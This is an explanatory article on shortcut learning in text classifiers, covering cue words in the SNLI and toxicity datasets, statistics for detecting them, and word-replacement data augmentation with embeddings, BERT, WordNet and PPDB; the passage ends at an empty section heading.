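# Word replacement as data augmentation against shortcut learning in text classifiers

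## Background: how text classifiers come to rely on single words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are the systems that sort reviews into positive and negative or flag abusive comments for a moderator. Developers usually train a modern classifier rather than write its rules by hand. They collect texts, pay people to label them, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

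The training data are N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a text and its label, and the classifier f with parameters θ gives each possible label a probability. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. A cue word is a word that happens to accompany one label in the training texts. Because the formula does not account for meaning, using a cue word lowers the loss whether or not the word has anything to do with why the label is right.

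*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding these patterns automatically, defines a spurious correlation as a label y and an attribute a for which P(y|a) differs from P(y) in the training data. This definition also includes words that are good reasons for a label, such as "terrible" in negative reviews, so someone who knows the task still has to judge which correlations are accidental. It also doesn't specify which correlations the classifier uses, and a trained model may use only some of those in its data.

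A classifier's reliance on a single word is easiest to see when researchers plant the word themselves. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took a collection of short texts labelled with emotions and deleted the word "honestly" wherever it occurred. They then added it to none of the neutral texts, a third of the "amusement" texts, two thirds of the "joy" texts and all of the "excitement" texts. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, was trained on these texts and scored 91.4% on test texts with the same pattern, but 20.3% when the pattern was reversed. A classifier that ignored "honestly" would have scored about the same on both. Larger language models were not reliably more robust.

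### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but not on the task in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which helped establish the term, gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape.

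The usual way of testing a classifier cannot detect this. Developers split their labelled data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any accidental pattern in the training part recurs in the test part. Accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data is called in-distribution accuracy. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position can both score highly on it, so the score does not show which rule the classifier learned. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently, where the training cues may no longer hold. The reversed "honestly" texts are an extreme case, and texts in which the word occurred equally often with every label would be a milder one.

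### The running example: SNLI

In natural language inference, a classifier is given one sentence, the premise, and predicts whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or could be true or false (neutral). By design, the correct answer depends on both sentences.

The best-known dataset for the task is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Its premises are photo captions, and about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without the photo and wrote three alternatives: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field"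 as an example. The true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one had the pets sitting on a couch. The procedure yielded 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels.

The labels are mostly sound. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers judge about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of those at least three of the five judgements agreed. The trouble lies in the wording. Workers who have to produce a false caption quickly fall back on a few habits, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced several of them:

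- "Sleeping" goes with contradiction, because someone asleep cannot be doing whatever the photo shows. One SNLI premise has a man inspecting a uniform, and its hypothesis is "The man is sleeping".
- "Nobody" also goes with contradiction. It denies the whole scene at once, as when a worker answers a caption about a boy in a pool by writing that nobody is in a pool.
- "Outdoors" goes with entailment. It is a safe generalisation of "beach" or "field", and it appears in the worked example that every worker could read.

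Each of these hypotheses is a reasonable response to the instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that no single example is wrong because of them. The problem is that some words appear mostly under one label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a label share P(contradiction|"sleeping") of 0.88, meaning that 88% of the examples with the word are labelled "contradiction". In a test set with the same proportions, a rule that labels every hypothesis containing "sleeping" as "contradiction" would get 88 out of 100 right without using the premise. If those hypotheses were split equally among the three labels, the rule would get about 33 right.

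In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to three language models and found the same sort of cues that crowd workers had produced. In the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, "outdoors" was again associated with entailment and "sleeping" with contradiction, and more than 10,000 of its contradictions contained the phrase "swimming in a pool". This suggests that the task and its instructions contribute to the pattern along with careless workers, although SNLI may also have been in the models' training data.

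### What the hypothesis alone gives away

Researchers train and test a hypothesis-only model on the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) without the first (the premise), to measure how much the hypothesis's wording reveals about the label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) defines this model as p̂ = softmax(Uz + c), where z is a numerical representation of the hypothesis, U and c are learned parameters, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. If the hypotheses held no clues to the label, the model could do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time on SNLI.

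A classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores about twice as well as one that always guesses the most common label. On the SNLI test set, Poliak and colleagues reached 69.00% from hypotheses alone, against 34.28% for the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with a far simpler classifier that only looks at which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. Later models can still predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, trained ELECTRA-small, a compact pre-trained language model, and got 69.37% from hypotheses alone and 88.32% from full pairs. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used the same model and got 61.6% and 89.4%. The two hypothesis-only scores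 differ by almost eight points on the same data, so comparisons are safest within one experiment, because scores depend on training as well as on the dataset.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and the ones it got wrong ("hard"). The best of their three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This suggests that the model used the shortcut, but it might have done well on the easy examples by reading the premise properly. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) therefore replaced the premises with uninformative ones. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still showed a gap of 23.3 percentage points between easy and hard hypotheses, which must have come from the hypotheses themselves.

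### A group's name as a sign of toxicity

Cue words also arise in text that was not written for a dataset. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect toxic comments, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

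The classifier learned to treat the word "gay" as an insult because of its training data, where the word appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Applying Bayes' rule to these rounded figures gives P(toxic|"gay") ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, six times the overall rate. About four in ten comments with the word were harmless, but the word is rare, so the classifier saw few such comments that could correct the error.

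The pattern persists with newer models. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from news sites. The model misclassified only 5.35% of the test comments overall, but its error rate was 16.5 percentage points higher on comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people than on comments that mentioned no group. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 129 comments mentioned gay or lesbian people, but the error rate was higher for all eight groups that Surana measured.

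### Replacing words, for two different reasons

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. In label-preserving replacement, the copy has some words changed but keeps the original label, on the assumption that the label still holds. For example, in a premise-hypothesis pair labelled as a contradiction, the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" becomes "The man is dozing", and the new pair is added to the training data as another contradiction. The assumption can fail, such as when swapping "outdoors" for "indoors" turns an entailment into a contradiction that still carries the old label. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, use the term "safety" for the probability that a change leaves the correct label intact.

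Word replacement began as a way to enlarge small datasets. Researchers were replacing words with synonyms by 2011, with mixed results. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), which became a standard reference, combined synonym replacement with random insertion, swapping and deletion of words. Averaged over five classification tasks, accuracy rose by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full training sets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for models already pre-trained on a large scale. Over the same period, researchers also began adding data to reduce bias. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 presumably non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles to even out the label shares of group names, without replacing any words. *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022) used augmentation to counter the cues in inference datasets,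 and Nguyen tested word replacement for this purpose on SNLI, using embedding neighbours, thesaurus synonyms and words sampled by tf-idf.

Improving accuracy with few labelled examples and reducing reliance on a shortcut need different evidence. For someone who has 500 labelled reviews and wants higher accuracy on similar ones, in-distribution accuracy measures the goal directly. It is a poor measure of shortcut reliance, because the cue is as useful in the test set as it was in training. A classifier can gain a point of accuracy by learning a wider vocabulary while still relying on "nobody" as heavily as before, or lose a point by giving up the shortcut, which had been producing correct answers.

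Testing whether a shortcut has been removed requires data in which the cue does not accompany its usual label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) sets up such a test by planting a token that accompanies its label 70% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and never in the test set. Nguyen uses a less direct measure, reporting the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model before and after augmentation alongside the accuracy of the full model. A drop in hypothesis-only accuracy means that a model can extract less from the hypotheses, but it does not establish that the full model relies less on the shortcut. In-distribution accuracy still matters as a measure of how much performance is lost in removing the shortcut.

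### The steps of the task

For a dataset like SNLI, the work runs in this order:

1. Find the cue words. Count which words go with which labels, and decide which of those links are accidents of how people wrote the texts.
2. Replace words. Choose a source of substitutes and the words to change, and generate the altered copies. In SNLI only the hypothesis changes, since that is where the cues are.
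3. Check the labels and the statistics. Read a sample of the new pairs to see whether their labels still hold, then recount the label shares in the enlarged training set. Copies that keep "nobody" and its label leave that word's share where it was.
4. Train the classifier on the original and altered examples together, and train a second one on the original data alone for comparison.
5. Test both classifiers on ordinary test data, and again on data where the cue no longer gives the label away.

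## Finding the words that give the label away

A hypothesis-only model can show that the hypotheses in a dataset give away their labels, but not which words are responsible. To find those words, developers count how often each word occurs with each label and rank the results. If word w occurs n(w) times in the training texts, and n(w, y) of those occurrences are in texts with label y, then the label share P(y|w) is n(w, y)/n(w). For a cue word, this is well above P(y), the overall share of label y, which is about a third in SNLI.

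Sorting the vocabulary by label share alone gives a useless list. A word that occurs only once has a 100% share for the label it appears with, so typos and rare names rank highest. The ranking must also account for frequency, and the four statistics below differ mainly in how much weight they give it. They work equally well for bigrams (pairs of adjacent words). The examples here are bigrams because Román Jaimes published SNLI counts for them.

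### Four ways to rank words

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the label share with its expected value:

PMI(w, y) = log [P(w, y) / (P(w) P(y))] = log [P(y|w) / P(y)]

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that ranking by PMI is the same as ranking by label share when all labels are equally common, so the problem with rare words remains. Gururangan and colleagues handled it by smoothing, adding 100 to each word–label count. A word seen once then has a share of 101/301, or 34%, instead of 100%, while "nobody is", with 1,784 uses that are practically all in contradictions, only falls to 90%. Gururangan and colleagues' top five words for contradiction in SNLI were "nobody", "sleeping", "no", "tv" and "cat". They attributed "cat" to the many photos of dogs, since mentioning a cat is an easy way to write a false caption for one. Even strong cues cover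 few examples; "sleeping" occurs in 3.2% of the contradictions.

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the frequency of the word and label together:

LMI(w, y) = P(w, y) · log [P(y|w) / P(y)]

Here P(w, y) is n(w, y) divided by the total number of word or bigram occurrences in the dataset. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used LMI on FEVER, a dataset of claims that a classifier must label as supported, refuted or undecided based on the evidence. The top bigram for refuted claims was "did not", with a label share of 83%. But "to be" was also in the top ten, with a share of only 50%, because it is so common. *FaVIQ* (2021), which introduced another fact-checking dataset, lists "is a", "of the" and "in the" among the top FEVER bigrams by LMI.

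To reduce the influence of such phrases, Román Jaimes replaced the frequency with its logarithm, which gives log-frequency LMI:

LF-LMI(w, y) = log n(w, y) · log [P(y|w) / P(y)]

Gardner and colleagues use a significance test instead. If p̂ is the observed label share, p₀ the share expected of an uninformative word (1/3 in SNLI) and n the number of uses, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the share, which is how much it would typically vary by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and the expected one.

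Román Jaimes's counts for contradiction illustrate the four measures. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, and "in the" 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions. For "is sleeping", PMI is ln(0.86 × 3) = 0.95. About 3,214 of its uses are in contradictions, so LMI is 3,214 × 0.95 ≈ 3,046 (leaving out the division by corpus size, which doesn't affect the ranking), and LF-LMI is ln(3,214) × 0.95 ≈ 7.7. The z-value is (0.86 − 0.333)/√(0.222/3,737) ≈ 68. The table gives the same calculations for "in the", for "nobody is" and for an imaginary bigram that occurs once.

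| Bigram | Uses | Contradiction share | PMI | LMI × corpus size | LF-LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 3,046 | 7.7 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 3,216 | 2.2 | 33 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1,960 | 8.2 | 60 |
| (used once) | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Román Jaimes's LMI scores for the first two, 3,097 and 3,269, are slightly higher than these, probably because the published shares are rounded. Either way, "in the" ranks above "is sleeping" on LMI and far below it on the other three measures. PMI does not distinguish "nobody is" from a bigram that occurred once.

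This is because the scores respond differently to frequency. Doubling a bigram's frequency while keeping its label share the same would leave its PMI unchanged, raise its LF-LMI slightly, raise its z by 41% and double its LMI. LMI therefore favours phrases that appear in many examples, while PMI favours phrases that almost always occur with one label, even if they are rare.

Román Jaimes considers LF-LMI the better detector, and the evidence for this is good for the contradiction label. All of LF-LMI's top 15 bigrams have label shares of at least 83%, whereas five of LMI's top 15 are below 50%. The evidence is weaker for the neutral label. LF-LMI ranks "tall human" first, with 587 uses, while LMI ranks "for a" first, with 7,685 uses and a label share of 68%. Román Jaimes treats "for a" as noise, but its label share is twice the expected one. It also fits a habit that Gururangan and colleagues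 had identified, in which workers make a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose that can't be confirmed from the photo. LMI's ranking is also consistent with the z-statistic, since Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest z-values of any words for the neutral label.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

Some words in a large vocabulary will have high z-values by chance. At a significance level of α = 0.01, testing 28,000 words, roughly the size of SNLI's vocabulary, would produce about 280 false alarms per label even in a dataset without any cues. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. This lowers the significance level to 0.01/28,000, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, so a word needs a z-value of about 4.96 to pass.

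Putting that value into the formula gives the smallest label share that counts as significant, p̂ = 1/3 + 2.34/√n. A word with 100 uses needs a share of 57%, but a word with 10,000 uses needs only 36%. "Man is" passes easily, with a z of about 13, although only 36% of its 56,721 uses are in contradictions. Gardner and colleagues argue that mild cues also matter, and report that trained models respond to words with high z-values. Still, a very common word may be significant even if it gives only a very small advantage in predicting the label.

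A larger dataset makes more words significant without making any of them a stronger cue. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a two-label dataset. Suppose a word initially appears equally often with both labels, but the people building the dataset discard each example that pairs it with the "wrong" label with probability r. For every remaining example with the favoured label, there are on average 1 − r with the other, so the favoured label's share is 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.2, the share is 56% regardless of the dataset's size. But z grows with the square root of n, so the same preference is undetected at 500 uses of the word and passes the corrected threshold at about 2,000.

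### Nguyen's test on ordinary nouns and verbs

Nguyen began with the commonest words rather than the most lopsided ones. A grammatical tagger picked out the main subject and main verb of each SNLI training hypothesis, and Nguyen then tested the five commonest nouns and five commonest verbs with a chi-square goodness-of-fit test:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum runs over the three labels, O is the number of times the word occurs with a label, and E is the number expected if the word followed the overall proportions. Unlike z, which tests one label at a time, χ² is large if any of the three shares differs greatly from its overall proportion.

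All ten words deviated significantly from the expected third. "Sitting" was the most extreme, with 54.49% of its uses in contradictions and only 16.17% in neutral hypotheses. The couch example in the workers' instructions may have contributed. "People" had 41.93% of its uses in entailments, which fits Gururangan and colleagues' description of workers making a hypothesis safely true by leaving out whether the photo shows men or women.

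The other deviations were mostly smaller. "Man" had a contradiction share of 35.13% and a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁹, so the deviation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than two percentage points. Nguyen's test shows that even ordinary words carry some information about the label. The test is less useful for choosing words to replace, because a list of the most common subjects and verbs leaves out "sleeping" and "nobody". Nguyen did not use the results to choose words, and left replacing the most biased words to future work.

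### Which correlations are spurious?

None of these statistics distinguishes an accidental cue from a good reason for a label. The standard test case is the word "amazing" in film reviews. In a sample from IMDB, a large collection of such reviews, *UNMASK* found that 83% of the reviews containing "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" were positive. Whether that makes "amazing" a spurious cue is disputed.

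Gardner and colleagues hold that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language understanding task. In their ideal dataset, P(y|w) would be equal for all labels, whatever the word. They argue that meaning comes from words in combination. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Its usual appearance in praise is a pattern in how people write reviews, and a classifier can rely on that pattern without understanding them. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but object to relying on it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands language.

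In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that balancing single words across labels does too little, and that balancing taken further does too much. To show that it does too little, they use a training set of four short reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a classifier can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong.

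Balancing pairs of words as well starts to remove useful information. In the same four reviews, only the pairs carry the sentiment, so if "very good" appeared in negative reviews as often as in positive ones, a classifier would have nothing left to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal from a dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing between the two extremes removes the cues and keeps the signal.

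They also doubt that balancing is desirable, because readers rely on default meanings when the context doesn't settle the matter. Someone who knows only that a review contains "amazing" would be right to guess that it is positive. They would rather give classifiers more training examples of negation and sarcasm, so that they learn what "not amazing" means, and let them decline to answer when a text is unclear. They make an exception for social biases, where they want to discourage the default. The toxicity classifier that reacted to the word "gay" is an example.

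Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows how unnatural reviews would have to be for "amazing" to be as common in negative ones as in positive ones. Suppose positive reviews use either plain praise or negated criticism, and negative reviews use either plain criticism or negated praise. If 90% of positive reviews use plain praise, words of praise are uninformative about the label only if 90% of negative reviews use negated praise, such as "not amazing". Hardly anyone writes that way, so real reviews will nearly always break Gardner and colleagues' rule, even if the people who collected them introduced no bias.

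Eisenstein instead considers whether changing a word would change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also less likely to hold elsewhere, since it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Judging the effect of a change requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein concludes that any definition of "spurious" must rely on such knowledge.

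In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) measure this idea with the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an example's label would change if a word were replaced with another that fits the context. The probability is low for a director's name such as "Spielberg" in a film review, which a classifier should ignore. It is high for "not" in many inference examples, because nobody could tell the right label without that word. A classifier has to use "not", but only in combination with the rest of the text.

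By this standard, someone building a review classifier should leave "amazing" alone and look for words like "Spielberg". Gardner and colleagues' strict rule makes more sense for inference data, where a hypothesis about a sleeping man is neither true nor false until the premise describes the scene. A classifier therefore loses nothing if "sleeping" alone no longer predicts the label. It still needs the word, because swapping "sleeping" for "standing" can change the correct answer, so the aim is to even out the word's label share rather than remove the word. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that if developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels.

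### A working procedure

The steps below combine these methods for a dataset like SNLI, in the same order as *UNMASK*'s automatic search. The cut-offs are conventions, and a smaller dataset may need looser ones.

1. **Set data aside.** Divide the training examples into a discovery part and a validation part with the same mix of labels. Keep all the hypotheses written for one caption together, because they often share words.
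2. **Count words and bigrams** in the discovery hypotheses, and drop the rare ones. *AmbiFC* (2021), a study of fact-checking data, considered only bigrams with more than 50 occurrences.
3. **Test every word against every label.** The z-statistic is adequate for large counts. *UNMASK* uses Fisher's exact test, which also works for small ones. It replaces the Bonferroni correction with the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and accepts the first k. This holds the expected proportion of false alarms in the list to α.
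4. **Require a minimum strength.** *UNMASK* sets a floor on the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the word is present divided by the odds when it is absent. With three equally common labels, a floor of 2 corresponds to a label share of about 50%. "Is sleeping" has an odds ratio of about 12 and "for a" about 4, so both stay. "In the", at about 1.5, drops out despite its z of 33.
5. **Order the remaining words by LMI.** With the weak phrases gone, its preference for common words becomes an advantage, since changing a common cue affects more training examples.
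6. **Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the validation part**, and keep only the words that pass again.
7. **Read the list** and decide which of the words are accidental.

Validation is necessary because the first pass picks the words with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high partly by luck, which does not carry over to new data. In FEVER, "does not" appeared with refuted claims in 78% of its uses in the training set but 68% in the development set, a separate portion of the data, while "did not" rose from 83% to 90%. Both remain well above a third, so both are real regularities in the dataset. Other correlations disappear altogether. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset built through a game, found a large overlap between the top ten FEVER bigrams in the training and development sets, but no bigram in its own data that strongly predicted the label in both.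 A developer who had looked only at the training set of that new dataset would have spent time on ten bigrams whose scores were mostly due to chance.

A correlation that passes the validation step may still reflect a good reason for the label, because good reasons recur in new data as reliably as bad ones. Automatic methods are still poor at telling good reasons from bad. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) scored words by how much their nearest neighbours in a language model changed during training. Of the 50 highest-scoring words in each of three datasets, only 40% to 53% were spurious.

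Ranking can also miss the words that matter. When *UNMASK* applied PMI to a collection of online comments, the top ten words for toxicity were all insults, which are good evidence of toxicity. None referred to any of the eight demographic groups marked in the data. For a toxicity classifier, it is safer to list group names in advance and check their label shares directly.

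## Replacing words with embedding neighbours or synonyms

Once a developer knows which words act as shortcuts to the label, they can make copies of the training texts with those words replaced. The replacements can come from a database of synonyms or from a word's embedding neighbours, the words whose vectors are closest to its own. Both methods need only a few lines of code, but they often produce words that mean something else. One or two such words usually leave a film review's label correct, but a single one can make the label wrong in natural language inference.

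### How word2vec represents words

Nguyen took embedding neighbours from word2vec, a method that learns a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers) for every word in a large collection of unlabelled text. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe a version of it called skip-gram. The training procedure moves through the text one word at a time and adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts the words around it. Every word w has a vector v_w for its role as the current word and another, u_w, for its role as a neighbour. The probability that word o occurs near word c is

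p(o|c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c)

The dot product u_o · v_c is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training maximizes the average of log p(o|c) over all pairs of words that occur within a few positions of each other.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or more, computing that sum at every step takes too long. Mikolov and colleagues therefore used negative sampling. For every real neighbour o, the procedure draws k random words and learns to tell the real one from the random ones by maximizing

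log σ(u_o · v_c) + Σᵢ log σ(−u_i · v_c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

They found that 5 to 20 random words work well for small collections, and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones.

This procedure gives two words similar vectors when they occur in similar contexts, without using their meanings directly. "Luggage" and "baggage", for example, both appear near "airport" and "lost". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives "school" and "university", and "lake" and "river", as examples of words with similar vectors. The words in each pair are related but aren't synonyms.

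### From vectors to an altered sentence

Nguyen generated the copies with nlpaug, an open-source Python library. Its embedding method works in four steps:

1. **Choose the positions.** By default the program picks 30% of the words at random, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten. It skips words that have no vector.
2. **Rank the vocabulary** by cosine similarity to the original word, and keep the k nearest. The default is k = 100.
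3. **Draw one candidate** at random from those k.
4. **Put it in the sentence**, matching the capital letter if it comes first.

Few words have close to 100 synonyms, so a pool of 100 neighbours will usually include words that aren't synonyms, and an equal draw makes the hundredth neighbour as likely to be chosen as the first. In *Improving short text classification through global augmentation methods*, Marivate and Sefara (2019) instead weighted the draw by cosine similarity, so that closer neighbours were chosen more often. Bayer and colleagues' survey describes other methods that set a minimum similarity or require the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original. Matching parts of speech prevents some grammatical errors, but the substitute can still have the wrong meaning.

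### Antonyms and words of the same category

The nearest neighbours of a word often include its opposite. People write "expensive restaurant" and "cheap restaurant" in similar sentences, so a method that learns from surrounding words gives the two adjectives similar vectors. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that in GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "west", "north" and "south", and the top five for "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Words of the same category, such as "British" and "American", are close for the same reason. Swapping a word for its opposite can reverse the correct label in sentiment data, as in Bayer and colleagues' example of "the movie was fantastic" becoming "the movie was horrible".

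Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors to reduce this problem. It takes lists of known antonyms A and synonyms S, defines the distance between two vectors as d = 1 − cos, and looks for new vectors that minimize the sum of three terms:

- Σ over A of max(0, 1 − d), which pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles
- Σ over S of d, which pulls synonyms together
- Σ over pairs that were close originally of max(0, d_new − d_old), which keeps old neighbours from drifting apart

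The three terms have equal weight, and a run takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The GloVe vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings in the SimLex-999 benchmark rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

Counter-fitting helps less with words of the same category. Mrkšić and colleagues listed word pairs that had wrongly high similarity in another set of vectors. Counter-fitting corrected "south" and "north", and "sunset" and "sunrise", but not "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast". The method used 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so at least 66% of the words had no listed antonym to be pushed away from. This is a serious gap for inference data, because replacing "groom" with "bride" does as much damage to a label as replacing "north" with "south".

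Most counter-fitted neighbours are also not synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words in news articles. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. None were antonyms, which counter-fitting is meant to remove. The other 27 or so had none of these relations to the original word. Some of them could be good paraphrases that WordNet lacks, but Chiang and Lee report that most were unrelated words.

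### Substitutes from a masked language model

Word2vec and GloVe give a word one vector for all its uses. A masked language model such as BERT can choose a substitute for a particular sentence, because it was trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. A developer hides a word, takes the model's most probable fillers and draws one. By default, nlpaug's *context word embs* module again replaces 30% of the words and draws from the top 100 candidates, with BERT as the model.

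Li, Hou and Che (2021) write in *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* that the approach reduces ambiguity because the model takes context into account. But many words fit a context without meaning the same thing. For example, "sleeping", "running" and "dead" all fit "The man is ___". Among BERT's top 30 fillers, Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, about a third as many as in the counter-fitted lists, and 0.06 antonyms. When they left the original word visible and took the model's other guesses for that position, the average number of right-sense synonyms rose to 0.14.

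Li and colleagues also describe conditional BERT, a variant that researchers fine-tuned to fill gaps using the text's label as well as its words. This makes sense for sentiment, where the label rules out "horrible" in a positive review. It is a doubtful choice for removing shortcuts from SNLI, because a model that learns which words fill the gaps in contradictions would learn to supply "sleeping" and "nobody", the words the developer wants to replace.

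### Synonyms from WordNet and PPDB

WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. Chiang and Lee use "recommend" as an example. Its synset is {recommend, commend} when it means expressing a good opinion, and {recommend, urge, advocate} when it means pushing for something. Of these synonyms, only "commend" fits a review that says "I highly recommend it".

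Most replacement programs don't work out which sense of a word the writer meant, and choose from the synonyms in all of its synsets. Chiang and Lee studied PWWS, an attack that swaps in WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier. They looked at 26,600 words it had replaced in news articles and found that about 20% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original, while 75% belonged to a different sense. The sense labels came from an automatic tool that makes mistakes, but the gap is too wide for those mistakes to explain all of it.

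The Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch released in 2013, is much larger, because a program extracted its entries from translated texts. If translators use two English words for the same foreign word, the two probably mean the same. The German "Gepäck" appears as "luggage" in some translations and as "baggage" in others, so the program pairs them. To score a pair, it adds up the evidence from every foreign word f that links the English words e₁ and e₂:

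p(e₂|e₁) = Σ_f p(f|e₁) · p(e₂|f)

Here p(f|e₁) is the share of cases in which e₁ corresponds to f, and p(e₂|f) is the share in which f corresponds to e₂. The method goes wrong when the foreign word has more than one meaning. The French "fille" can mean "girl" or "daughter", so the method links those two words, although replacing "girl" with "daughter" can turn a true hypothesis into one that is only possible. A later version, PPDB 2.0, marks the type of relation between the words. Mrkšić and colleagues used its "equivalence" pairs as synonyms and its "exclusion" pairs as antonyms, and a developer can filter replacements by the same relation types.

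### Sampling rules and default rates

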